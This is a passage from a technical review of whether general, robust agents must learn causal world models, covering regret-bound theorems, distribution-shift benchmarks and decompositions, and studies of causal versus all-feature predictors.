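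Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent must handle. The formal version of "exactly 25 successes in 50 attempts" lists every order in which the successes could come, about 126 trillion in all. Cifuentes replaced such goals with a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, a form that Richens and colleagues had already used in their experiment. For instance, if an agent is indifferent between one success and three failures in a row, then P = (1 − P)³, so P is about 0.32. For deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, the error then falls in proportion to log n/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

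Cifuentes also extended the theorem to partial observability, proving that it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot can satisfy the gripper goals by moving at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually make all 50 attempts. The only choice that requires any knowledge is the first one, between red and blue. The goals refer to the true state of the environment, so the robot can achieve one without ever finding out. Cifuentes acknowledges this "weirdness" and notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized. The result does fail in general for goals about what the agent observes, because if everything looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

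### Low regret on average

Nayebi replaces the worst-case bound with a bound on average regret over a specified set of goals, and also allows the agent to randomise.

The argument treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that picks the wrong option 10% of the time succeeds in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of cases, which is 6.7% below the best possible 75%. In general, if the better option's chance of success is ½ + m and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, then its proportional regret is

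δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

Low average regret over many bets therefore implies that the agent rarely makes the wrong bet, except when the two options are nearly equal.

Nayebi applies this to goals like the one with the gripper, averaging over all transitions and all thresholds k. If the average regret is δ̄, the first theorem in the paper implies that

average error ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n

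where n is the number of attempts. The constants t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) depend on a number γ between 0 and 1/2, which marks how lopsided a bet must be to count as clear. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 5%, the first two terms add up to about 0.25 for 100 attempts and 0.09 for 10,000. They never fall below 0.075, because δ̄/c doesn't depend on n. A larger γ lowers this floor, but c is always less than 1, so the floor stays above the average regret itself.

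A tighter proof couldn't remove the floor entirely. Suppose an agent believes that the gripper works 60% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. With a very large number of attempts, it loses almost every bet whose threshold lies between 50% and 60% of the attempts, and wins almost every other bet it could win. Those thresholds make up a tenth of the total, so its average regret is about 0.1, as is its error, and more attempts don't bring either to zero. A worst-case bound on regret excludes this agent because its regret on the bets between 50% and 60% approaches 1. That exclusion is why the error bounds of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes can shrink to zero.

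Nayebi also handles partial observability in a different way, using bets on what the agent will observe, such as whether a robot will see a red light if it turns left twice. Even perfect yes-or-no bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs pairs of four-state environments in which the best bet is the same on every test, although some of the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the observer also has to offer lotteries with known odds as alternatives, which again provide something to compare the unknown probability with. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, this means a typical error of at most 0.15.

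A related theorem concerns memory. Suppose a robot can reach the same doorway from two corridors, and the right bet about what lies beyond depends on which corridor it took. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two, it must make the same bet in both cases. When each correct bet would win at least 75% of the time, the robot's regret averages at least a third across the two cases. According to Nayebi, other recent extensions by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues (both 2026) recover models explicitly, but only in fully observed settings.

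### What success on new goals leaves open

All these results about goals recover transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), but not causal links between variables that change at the same moment.

For example, suppose an agent operates a machine. If the agent runs it fast for a minute, there is a 40% chance that the machine gets hot and shakes, a 40% chance that it does neither, a 10% chance that it only gets hot, and a 10% chance that it only shakes. An agent that knows these probabilities for every state and action can pursue any goal about heat and shaking as well as possible, whichever of the two causes the other. Then a technician bolts the machine to the floor so that it can't shake. The chance that it gets hot drops from 50% to 20% if shaking causes heat, but stays at 50% if heat causes shaking. The agent's earlier success on goals doesn't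 show which will happen.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. An agent's success across many tasks, however varied, is therefore not evidence that it satisfies the robustness premise. Nayebi places the same limit on the average-regret result. The recovered probabilities describe the effects of interventions only if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, and even then they cover only interventions on the agent's own actions.

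The gap may be smaller for agents that act quickly. If a machine heats up several seconds after it starts shaking, an agent that observes it ten times a second will see the shaking first, and its transition probabilities will reflect the delay. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities contain some causal information, but leave the question of how much to future work.

A theorem that combined Nayebi's weaker assumption with Richens and Everitt's stronger conclusion would be useful, but there seems to be no average-regret version of the domain-shift theorem so far. Nayebi averages over goals within one environment. Part of that argument might carry over to domain shifts, since a decision under a mixture of interventions is also a kind of bet. But there are so many possible shifts that an agent could fail every one that tests a particular causal link with almost no effect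 on its average. An average-regret theorem would have to specify which shifts to average over and give enough weight to the ones that test each link.

### Agents that visit only part of their environment

Many agents also follow routines that never take them into large parts of their environment. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) describe the smaller model that is enough to predict what happens within such a routine. They call it support-restricted because it covers only the sequences of actions and observations that can occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

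In their example, the environment has a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. One action resets it by a fair coin toss, and the other holds it where it is. After each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the state. An agent that keeps holding the state can become ever more certain of it, so a model that covers every possible course of action has to track infinitely many degrees of belief. But suppose the agent always resets the state after holding it once or twice. It then gets at most three readings before the next reset. If each reading has a 20% chance of being wrong, the agent can have at most seven degrees of belief that the state is 1, ranging from about 1.5% to 98.5%. A small model of these is enough to predict everything that will happen to this agent, but it need not predict what a hundred holds in a row would reveal.

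Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's own experience may therefore encode this joint routine rather than the environment as a whole. Such an agent can have low regret as long as the routine continues. If a shift forces it off the routine, it needs predictions that its model never had to make.

The performance theorems also give partial results when their premise holds only in part. The procedure of Richens and colleagues uses a separate set of goals for each transition, so an agent that is competent on only some of these sets reveals only the corresponding probabilities. With interventions, partial competence can reveal a causal link without revealing its strength. In the treat-or-wait clinic, suppose an agent responds well to every change to the bacterium but not to drugs that act directly on the inflammation. It still treats when everyone is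 a carrier and waits when nobody is, so its choices show that the bacterium affects inflammation. The point between those cases where it switches from waiting to treating shows that the inflammation rates of carriers and non-carriers average 50%, but an observer can't tell whether the rates are 80% and 20% or 51% and 49%.

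## Formal interventions compared with the shifts that deployed systems meet

The robustness premise covers every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including many that no deployed system will face. Deployed systems also face changes that are hard to describe as interventions. How much the theorem implies about deployed systems depends on how far these two sets of changes overlap.

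### What the theorem's class contains and leaves out

Mixtures of interventions can produce any joint distribution, but they don't cover every possible change. The same distribution can arise in different ways, and an agent may need different knowledge to cope with each. Suppose a new strain of the bacterium reaches the treat-or-wait clinic and inflames 95% of carriers instead of 80%, while the rate among non-carriers stays at 20%. No mixture of local interventions on inflammation alone can do this, because such interventions apply the same rule to carriers and non-carriers. They can shrink or reverse the difference between the two groups' rates but can't widen it.

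A mixture can still match the new statistics by fixing both variables for every patient: 57% inflamed carriers, 3% healthy carriers, 8% inflamed non-carriers and 32% healthy non-carriers. An agent told only about the new strain isn't given these figures, and has to combine the news with what it knows about how common the bacterium is. The theorem covers this case indirectly, because an agent robust to the whole class has enough information to handle any replaced probability table.

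Richens and Everitt name several changes that fall outside the class, including the arrival of new variables. If patients start arriving with a virus that nobody included in the model, the model has no variable to intervene on. They also exclude changes to the agent's decision or its utility, so the theorem doesn't cover a clinic that gains a second drug to choose from.

Richens and Everitt also exclude selection effects, such as a clinic that starts to accept only patients referred by another doctor. This is in tension with their point that mixtures of interventions can reach any distribution, since a mixture can match the joint distribution of bacteria and inflammation among referred patients. An agent that knows this distribution has all it needs for an unmediated decision. The exclusion matters when the agent learns only that referrals are now compulsory, because it must then know what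 makes doctors refer people, and the model has no variable for that. The premise requires an agent to cope with at least the interventions in the class, but Richens and Everitt don't claim that every real shift is an intervention.

That already requires far more than ordinary experience does, because the class includes extreme settings of every cause, hidden or observed. These extremes are largely what expose a wrong causal model. For example, the clinic agent that has the arrow backwards thinks the bacterium has no effect on inflammation. If the share of carriers falls from 60% to 55%, inflammation still affects 53% of patients, so treating everyone remains the best choice and the agent has zero regret. At 45% carriers it loses 0.03 per patient, and it exceeds a regret bound of 0.05 only when the share falls below about 42%. If a vaccine eliminates the bacterium, the agent loses 0.3 per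 patient.

There are also far more possible interventions than natural data can supply. One widely used dataset for predicting Americans' incomes has nine input variables and covers 51 regions, so a model trained on one region can be tested on the other 50. Even if the inputs and the outcome were all binary, they would allow about a million combinations of local interventions.

### Five kinds of real shift

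Real shifts can be sorted by what changes. In the simplest kind, the mix of inputs changes, but the way the outcome depends on them stays much the same. For example, in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models on 2010 census data to predict who in New York had public health insurance, then tested them on 2017 data. Changes in the inputs accounted for more of the lost performance than changes in how insurance depended on them.

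People with the same recorded characteristics sometimes have different outcomes in the new setting. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained models to predict whether Californians earned at least $50,000 and applied them in Puerto Rico. The largest differences were among college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

Selection changes which cases enter the data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) constructs an example from real census records to imitate a survey taken near a college campus. A model trained to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. Training on people of all ages raised this to 73%. In a milder version, where young people were overrepresented, giving their records less weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Selection by age changes the distribution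 of inputs, because age is one of the inputs. Selection that depends on the outcome, or on something unrecorded, can also change the relation between inputs and outcome.

New kinds of object pose a different problem. One task in *WILDS*, a benchmark from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), is to predict how molecules behave in biological tests. The dataset has about 438,000 molecules built on 120,000 scaffolds, or core structures, and the molecules in the test set have scaffolds that never occur in training. Describing this shift as an intervention requires variables that old and new molecules share, such as the presence of particular chemical groups.

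Finally, people may react to the system, as when spammers reword their messages to get past a filter. Cai and colleagues list changes in user behaviour among the causes of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, but they don't measure a change in user behaviour in any of their case studies. If people react to the agent's decisions, the task is mediated, so Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension applies instead of the original theorem.

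These categories don't correspond one-to-one to causal mechanisms. In the hospital ward from the background section, infection causes fever, and a doctor infers infection from fever. Suppose an outbreak doubles the infection rate from 20% to 40%. The share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 42%, which is a change in inputs. The chance that a feverish patient is infected rises from 69% to 86%, which is a change in the relation. Both result from a change in a single mechanism, the one that determines how many people become infected.

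### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

Cai and colleagues devised a method for dividing a drop in performance between inputs and relation. Let P be the training population and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error in each for people with inputs x. The method compares the two at a common mix of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both populations:

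s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and last terms change the mix of inputs and hold the relation fixed, while the middle term does the reverse.

For example, suppose the training population is 80% young and 20% old, and the new population is the reverse. The model's error rate is 10% for the young and 30% for the old in training, and 15% and 40% in the new population. Its overall error rises from 14% to 35%. The common mix is half young and half old, with an error of 20% under the training relation and 27.5% under the new one. The first and third terms, 6 and 7.5 percentage points, add up to the 13.5 points due to the change in inputs. The second term is the 7.5 points due to the change in the relation. Other definitions of the common mix can give different figures,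 though Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to the income example. Accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. They attributed 89% of the drop (about 9.2 points) to the relation and the rest to the inputs. They suspected that the data lacked an important variable, language, because well-paid jobs in California usually require English while most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the drop shrank to 2.1 points.

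This example is close to the theorem's setting, because English proficiency is a plausible hidden cause of income, and changing how common it is counts as a mixture of interventions on a hidden variable. Even if English affected income identically in both places, the relation between the recorded inputs and income would still change. An agent that satisfied the premise would have to adjust its predictions when told how many Puerto Ricans speak English well, but not which ones. Adding English proficiency to the inputs may not help elsewhere. It made no significant difference when Wang and colleagues applied the Californian models to South Dakota.

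None of these figures measures regret, because incomes in Puerto Rico may be harder to predict from the original nine inputs. To measure regret, someone would have to use Puerto Rican data to estimate the accuracy of the best possible predictor.

A changed relation is also hard to measure when the two populations barely overlap. If an occupation exists only in the new region, nobody can compare its incomes across the two regions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of a changed relation is ill-defined in such cases, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated from finite samples. Cai and colleagues compare relations only where the populations overlap, and assign the rest of the loss to inputs. A large input term may therefore include loss from a changed relation that nobody could have checked.

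Another recent method doesn't need a prediction model. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains two classifiers to guess which dataset a record came from. One sees only the inputs, and the other also sees the outcome. If the outcome makes guessing easier, the datasets must differ in some way that their inputs can't explain. In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, a measure based on this comparison ranked every pair in which the relation between inputs and outcome had changed above every pair in which only the inputs had changed. Only one of the nine other measures did as well. It estimates a similar quantity, and it failed on data with 64 or more dimensions.

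The distinction affects how a developer should respond. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies Cai and colleagues' decomposition to language models that stand in for consumers in market research. If a simulated panel contains too many young city dwellers, the company can give them less weight. If the model also exaggerates how eager young city dwellers are to buy a product, reweighting won't fix that error, and the company has to correct the answers using data from real customers or abandon the panel.

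Some methods attribute a change to particular causal mechanisms, not just to inputs or relations. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) does this for a change in a single variable, such as a rise in its average, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) does it for a change in a model's performance. Both use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. Suppose that changing mechanism A alone lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points, changing B alone lowers it by 2, and changing both lowers it by 10. A accounts for 4 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second. Its share is the average, 6 points, which leaves 4 for B. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero. These methods need a list of candidate mechanisms, so they can identify which part of a causal model has shifted, but they can't establish that the causal model was right.

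### What benchmarks have measured

Before *WILDS*, much research on distribution shift relied on artificial changes, such as recolouring handwritten digits or adding noise to photographs. Koh and colleagues instead collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, including tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse after every shift. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although it was trained on images from both.

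These results can't show how often natural shifts do harm, since Koh and colleagues only included shifts that caused a large drop in performance. They describe five datasets they left out because the drop wasn't large enough, including one for recognising objects on roads in new locations and another for judging the sentiment of reviews of new product categories. The models are also several years old, so *WILDS* is now a better guide to the kinds of shift that occur than to how well current models handle them.

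Most of its datasets consist of images, text or code. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) pointed out that researchers had paid little attention to tabular data, even though lenders and hospitals use it for important decisions. The *TableShift* benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare, each with its own distribution shift.

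The study by Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark is called WhyShift, asked what had changed in such data as well as how much accuracy fell. Its first version examined seven shifts closely:

| Prediction | Shift | Larger source of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | Relation, by far |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | Relation, by far |
| Long taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | Relation, by far |
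| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | Relation |
| Severity of road accidents | California to Oregon | Relation |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | Inputs |
| Income | Younger to older people (constructed) | Inputs, by far |

A revised version from 2025 covers 172 pairs of populations from eight datasets. Changes in the relation were most often the main cause, though the paper gives their share of the pairs as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. Wang and colleagues contrast this with machine-learning research, which heavily emphasizes changed inputs. They also found that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

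Tables may be unusual in this respect. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs of populations from three tabular datasets and again found that changes in the relation between inputs and outcome were more prevalent, whereas changes in inputs dominate in images. Zeng and colleagues explain that a photograph usually contains everything needed to label it, and people label similar photographs consistently. A row in a table typically omits some causes of the outcome, and the distribution of those causes may differ from place to place. If this explanation is right, hidden causes shift often in practice, so the theorem's requirement concerning such shifts is more than a mathematical convenience.

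A large shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes eight business tasks, such as predicting payment terms and shipping points. At least half of the input variables changed significantly in every task, but accuracy rose in six of them, once by 63 points. One reason is that accuracy can rise when common categories become more common. The paper classifies four of the shifts as mainly changes in inputs and four as mixed, but the measures it reports with this classification don't compare outcomes for matching inputs. The classification is therefore weak evidence about how often the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

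### Few large changes or many small ones

The benchmarks record how predictions fail, but they don't show how many causal mechanisms change in a typical shift. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) proposes the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which states that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of its causal mechanisms. The hypothesis is based on the idea that mechanisms are independent, so changing one doesn't alter the others or reveal anything about them.

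*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses the example of a child who chooses where on a track to release a ball, while a sensor measures the ball's speed. An older child tends to choose higher starting points, which changes the distribution of positions but not how position affects speed. To change the distribution of speeds while keeping the usual starting position for each speed, someone would have to replace the child and adjust the sensor in exactly matching ways, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

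Sparse shifts can reveal the direction of causation. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, proved that if X causes Y and either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes, then both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change too, barring exact cancellations. In the hospital ward outbreak, only the infection table changes if the arrow runs from infection to fever, but both tables change if the arrow is reversed. Perry and colleagues therefore count how many tables differ between each pair of environments under every candidate graph, and choose the graph with the lowest count. If both mechanisms change at once, the counts are equal and the direction stays unknown. Pooling many environments can create this problem even when any two of them differ in only one mechanism.

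Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, take the opposite view of shift, as many small, random changes that affect every part of a distribution. Their model divides the space of possible outcomes into many small pieces and multiplies the probability of each by a random factor. Averages then vary between populations by more than sampling error would explain. An example is several laboratories that follow the same protocol but differ slightly in their participants, equipment and procedures. *Calibrated inference* (2022) had already treated such differences as random, and *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies the idea to studies that replicate an experiment at several sites.

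The relation between inputs and outcome varies too. For a group A, the average outcome moves by a random amount whose typical size is

s × (standard deviation of the outcome within A) / √P(A)

where s measures the strength of the shift. With s = 0.02 and a yes-or-no outcome that is equally likely either way, the rate in the whole population typically moves by about one percentage point. In a group that makes up 1% of the population, it moves by about ten. There may be no feature of the data whose relation to the outcome stays fixed.

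Their main evidence is from gene activity in 44 human tissues. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they measured how strongly the activity of the two genes varied together in each tissue. For some pairs of tissues, the measurements in one tissue explained 71% of the variation in the other, while for others they explained 2%. The random model predicts such patterns because it describes how similarly two populations have shifted with a single number, whatever one measures in them.

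They also predicted incomes in other states using data from California and Puerto Rico. Errors rose as the share of Puerto Rican data grew, even when they weighted each person by resemblance to the target population. Giving each dataset a single overall weight prevented this. The result is useful in practice, but it's weaker support for the theory, since giving less weight to an unrepresentative dataset could help under either account.

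The accounts are hard to tell apart because a sparse change can look dense when the data omit a variable. If English proficiency affects income, occupation and migration, a change in proficiency will appear as three changes in a dataset that omits it. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) tries to separate real changes in a mechanism from apparent ones caused by hidden causes or selection, and treats variables that repeatedly shift together as a warning sign. But it assumes that the real changes are sparse. So does *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys and builds in a low expected probability that any mechanism changes. A sensible graph from either method would give the hypothesis some support, but neither method tests it directly. Adding one variable removed most of the drop in Puerto Rico, which fits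 the sparse account. The same variable did not help in South Dakota, which suggests that other states differ from California in other ways.

The two accounts have different implications for how much of a causal graph natural shifts could test. Under the sparse account, they could eventually test most of it. Suppose each mechanism changes in 10% of shifts, independently of the others. For a cause and its effect, 18% of shifts change exactly one of the two mechanisms, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent shifts does so is 98%. One such shift is enough to test that part of the graph if a researcher can measure both variables precisely and knows that no hidden cause varies within an environment. The calculation is less informative about an agent's score, because a shift tests the agent's causal beliefs only if it is large enough to change the best decision. Mechanisms that never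 vary remain untested. If 60% of patients carry the same bacterium in every clinic, an agent can treat patients optimally in all of them without knowing what the bacterium does.

Under the dense account, natural shifts might never reveal the direction of an arrow, however many environments an agent visits. The formula for a random shift has the same form if X and Y change places, so the changes can't be used to tell which direction is correct. Good performance across hundreds of sites would still be valuable evidence that the agent can cope with the next site of the same kind. But if every shift moves the rates in the treat-or-wait clinic by only a point or two, an agent that has the arrow backwards will go on treating everyone, and treating everyone will almost always be the right decision.

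## Whether good performance under real shifts needs causal knowledge

Real systems that cope with change may have causal knowledge, or they may do so without it, like the clinic agent that had the causal arrow backwards. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing predictors that use only the causes of an outcome with predictors that use any variable that improves prediction.

### When direct causes predict best

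The usual argument for causal predictors concerns the worst case. Suppose a predictor has to estimate Y from some features X, and someone may set those features to any values at all. A feature that merely correlates with Y then stops being informative, while the direct causes of Y go on affecting it as before. Nastl and Hardt credit Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, with the formula

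θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

where Q ranges over every way of setting the features from outside. In words, the true causal coefficients give the smallest worst-case loss. For this to apply to a real predictor, its features must include all the direct causes of Y, and nothing may intervene on Y itself.

Real interventions have a limited size, however, and Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, showed that causal coefficients can then be needlessly cautious. In one of their examples, X and Y could be the activity levels of two genes, and H the activity of a hidden gene that regulates both:

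H = noise, X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

Each noise term has a variance of 1, and A is +1 or −1 depending on the batch of experiments. If someone raises X by one unit, Y rises by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression, which minimises the average squared error on the training data, gives 1.67. This is higher because X tends to be high when H is high, and H also raises Y.

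Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. It splits the prediction error, Y − bX, into a part that the batch A predicts and a part that it doesn't, and chooses b to minimise

E[(part A doesn't predict)²] + γ E[(part A predicts)²]

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and in this example b approaches the causal coefficient as γ grows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the whole expression equals the worst mean squared error under shifts in the same directions as those in training, but up to √γ times as large. With γ = 5, b is 1.29. The equations imply these errors when X shifts by a fixed amount:

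| Shift in X | Ordinary regression (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression (b = 1.29) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

At a shift of 1, ordinary regression has the lowest error of the three methods. At 3, it has the highest error and anchor regression has the lowest. At 4, the causal coefficient has the lowest. But the causal coefficient offers no protection if the shift affects the hidden gene, H, instead. When H rises by 3 and the batches vary as before, the causal coefficient has an error of 41, compared with about 20 for ordinary regression.

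But using only direct causes isn't the same as having a causal model. An agent that knew the equations, and knew that X had shifted by t, would subtract t before treating X as evidence about H, much as a doctor treats a patient's temperature as evidence of infection. It would predict 2X − t, with an error of 3 for any t. The causal coefficient's error is equally stable under shifts in X but always 2 higher, so by the robustness premise's standard it has substantial regret even when nothing has shifted. Experiments that restrict a predictor to causal features therefore test a narrower idea than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

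### Causal features in tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the narrower idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, most of them from the *TableShift* benchmark. They sorted each task's features by causal role, using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes task, for example, they labelled four of the 25 features causal (education, past smoking, sex and marital status). A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some that diabetes can also affect, such as obesity and diet. They classed six others, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes. They then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features and tested them in new domains, such as other regions or groups of people.

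In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where Nastl and Hardt had identified such effects. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also tried algorithms designed to find stable causal relations. These algorithms never outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

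The study also tested 500 random subsets of features per task to check whether mislabelled features explained the result. Almost none significantly beat the full set. The few exceptions were all in a task about predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where it helped to leave out which skill the question tests. This is odd because that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

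The causal sets were often tiny, though. For predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, Nastl and Hardt used 5 causal features out of 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than give the more common answer every time. The differences in accuracy therefore partly reflect how much information each model had. The fall in accuracy between domains is a fairer measure, and it doesn't favour causal features either. The fall was significantly smaller with all the features than with only the causal ones in 7 tasks, and about the same with all the features as with the arguably causal ones in 15 of the 16.

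Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the study never tested the theory, because the theory's assumptions didn't hold. They examined three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. Many features labeled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relations to the outcome, while many non-causal features had hardly changed. Since a complete set of causes should predict the outcome in the same way everywhere, they concluded that either the labels were wrong or the data omitted some causes.

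They also simulated an outcome that depends on one "causal" feature and several "non-causal" ones. The predictor that used only the causal feature did better when the effect of the non-causal features reversed in the test data, and the predictor that used all the features did better when nothing reversed. However, the supposedly non-causal features help to generate the outcome in the simulation's equation. The simulation therefore shows that dropping features whose relation to the outcome will reverse improves prediction, whether or not those features are causes.

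Omitted causes seem likely to explain the income task results, given how much difference English proficiency made between California and Puerto Rico. That would reconcile the results with the theory, but it makes the theory harder to use. Machlanski and colleagues say that real datasets rarely include every cause of the outcome, so a developer who picks out the known causes can't count on them being stable.

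Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler reason why using all the features works. If domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best guess for each kind is the same everywhere. The relation between features and outcome often changes too, but the best guess can still stay the same. Suppose 80% of people with a certain record earn over $50,000 in one state and 60% do in another. "Yes" is the best guess in both states, so a model that answers "yes" for these people is 20 points less accurate in the second state but has no regret in either.

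### Methods that search for stable features

With images, researchers can't list the causal features, so they have tried to make networks find them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a network on several domains to find a representation of the images for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. Researchers hope that accidental correlations differ between domains and so are excluded from the representation.

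*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. The comparison used 45,900 trained networks and DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. When each method was tuned on data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in unseen domains and IRM averaged 66.0%. No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the tuning procedures tested.

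IRM did have an advantage on one dataset, Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are red or green and the correlation between colour and label flips between domains. *OoD Bench* (2022) points out that earlier research had concentrated on datasets without such flips. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned both methods on data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training scored 58.5%. Without that data, both scored about 52%. IRM could exploit a stable feature, but the training domains gave no reliable way to choose the settings it needed to do so.

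Recent work has confirmed that ordinary training fails when correlations reverse. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a simplified Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. A predictor trained in the ordinary way falls to 14% accuracy, while one that uses only shape stays near 85%. The comparison is unfair, however, because the experimenter chose the second predictor's feature.

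*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that a method can beat ordinary training by a wide margin. It trains a classifier to do well under a range of plausible new distributions, using a very small unlabelled sample from the new domain. Accuracy rose by 38.9 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds, where a bird's usual background can mislead the classifier, but by only 6.6 points on a version of Colored MNIST. Most of the other methods in the paper gained little on these tests, and some did worse than ordinary training. DomainBed's methods had no data from the new domain, so the sample may explain as much of the improvement as the algorithm does.

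### Accuracy before and after a shift

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data. This was true across many models and several shifts, including new regions in satellite images and new cameras in wildlife photographs. If accidental correlations were a common danger, the models that exploit them best should instead do well before a shift and badly after it. The relationship between accuracy before and after a shift held for different architectures, training times and amounts of data, but it was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for tissue slides from new hospitals.

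Others have since found cases where the pattern reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this happens in several real datasets, and argued that earlier studies could miss it because of the models they compared. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to produce a negative correlation.

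In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that most leading benchmarks are poor tests of methods meant to stop models from depending on accidental correlations. They worked out when a shift can reliably test for this dependence, and found that under those conditions, models' accuracy on the original data shouldn't have a strong positive correlation with their accuracy on the shifted data. Most leading benchmarks do show that correlation. This is a good argument about how to test methods, but a benchmark chosen because models fail on it, like *WILDS*, can't show how common such failures are.

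Some evidence suggests that accidental correlations fail more often than overall scores indicate. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models that do better on ordinary data do worse. An average can hide such a group. Suppose one classifier gets 85% of ordinary wildlife photographs right and 30% of those with unusual backgrounds, while another gets 75% and 45%. If a fifth of the photographs have unusual backgrounds, the first classifier still scores higher overall, by 74% to 69%.

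The reversals are hard to put down to chance, even though the search looks for them, because the examples in each group had something recognisable in common and some groups made up more than half of the test set. Miller and colleagues' finding about overall accuracy still holds, but it no longer supports the inference that harmful correlations are rare.

### Training that already covers the shift

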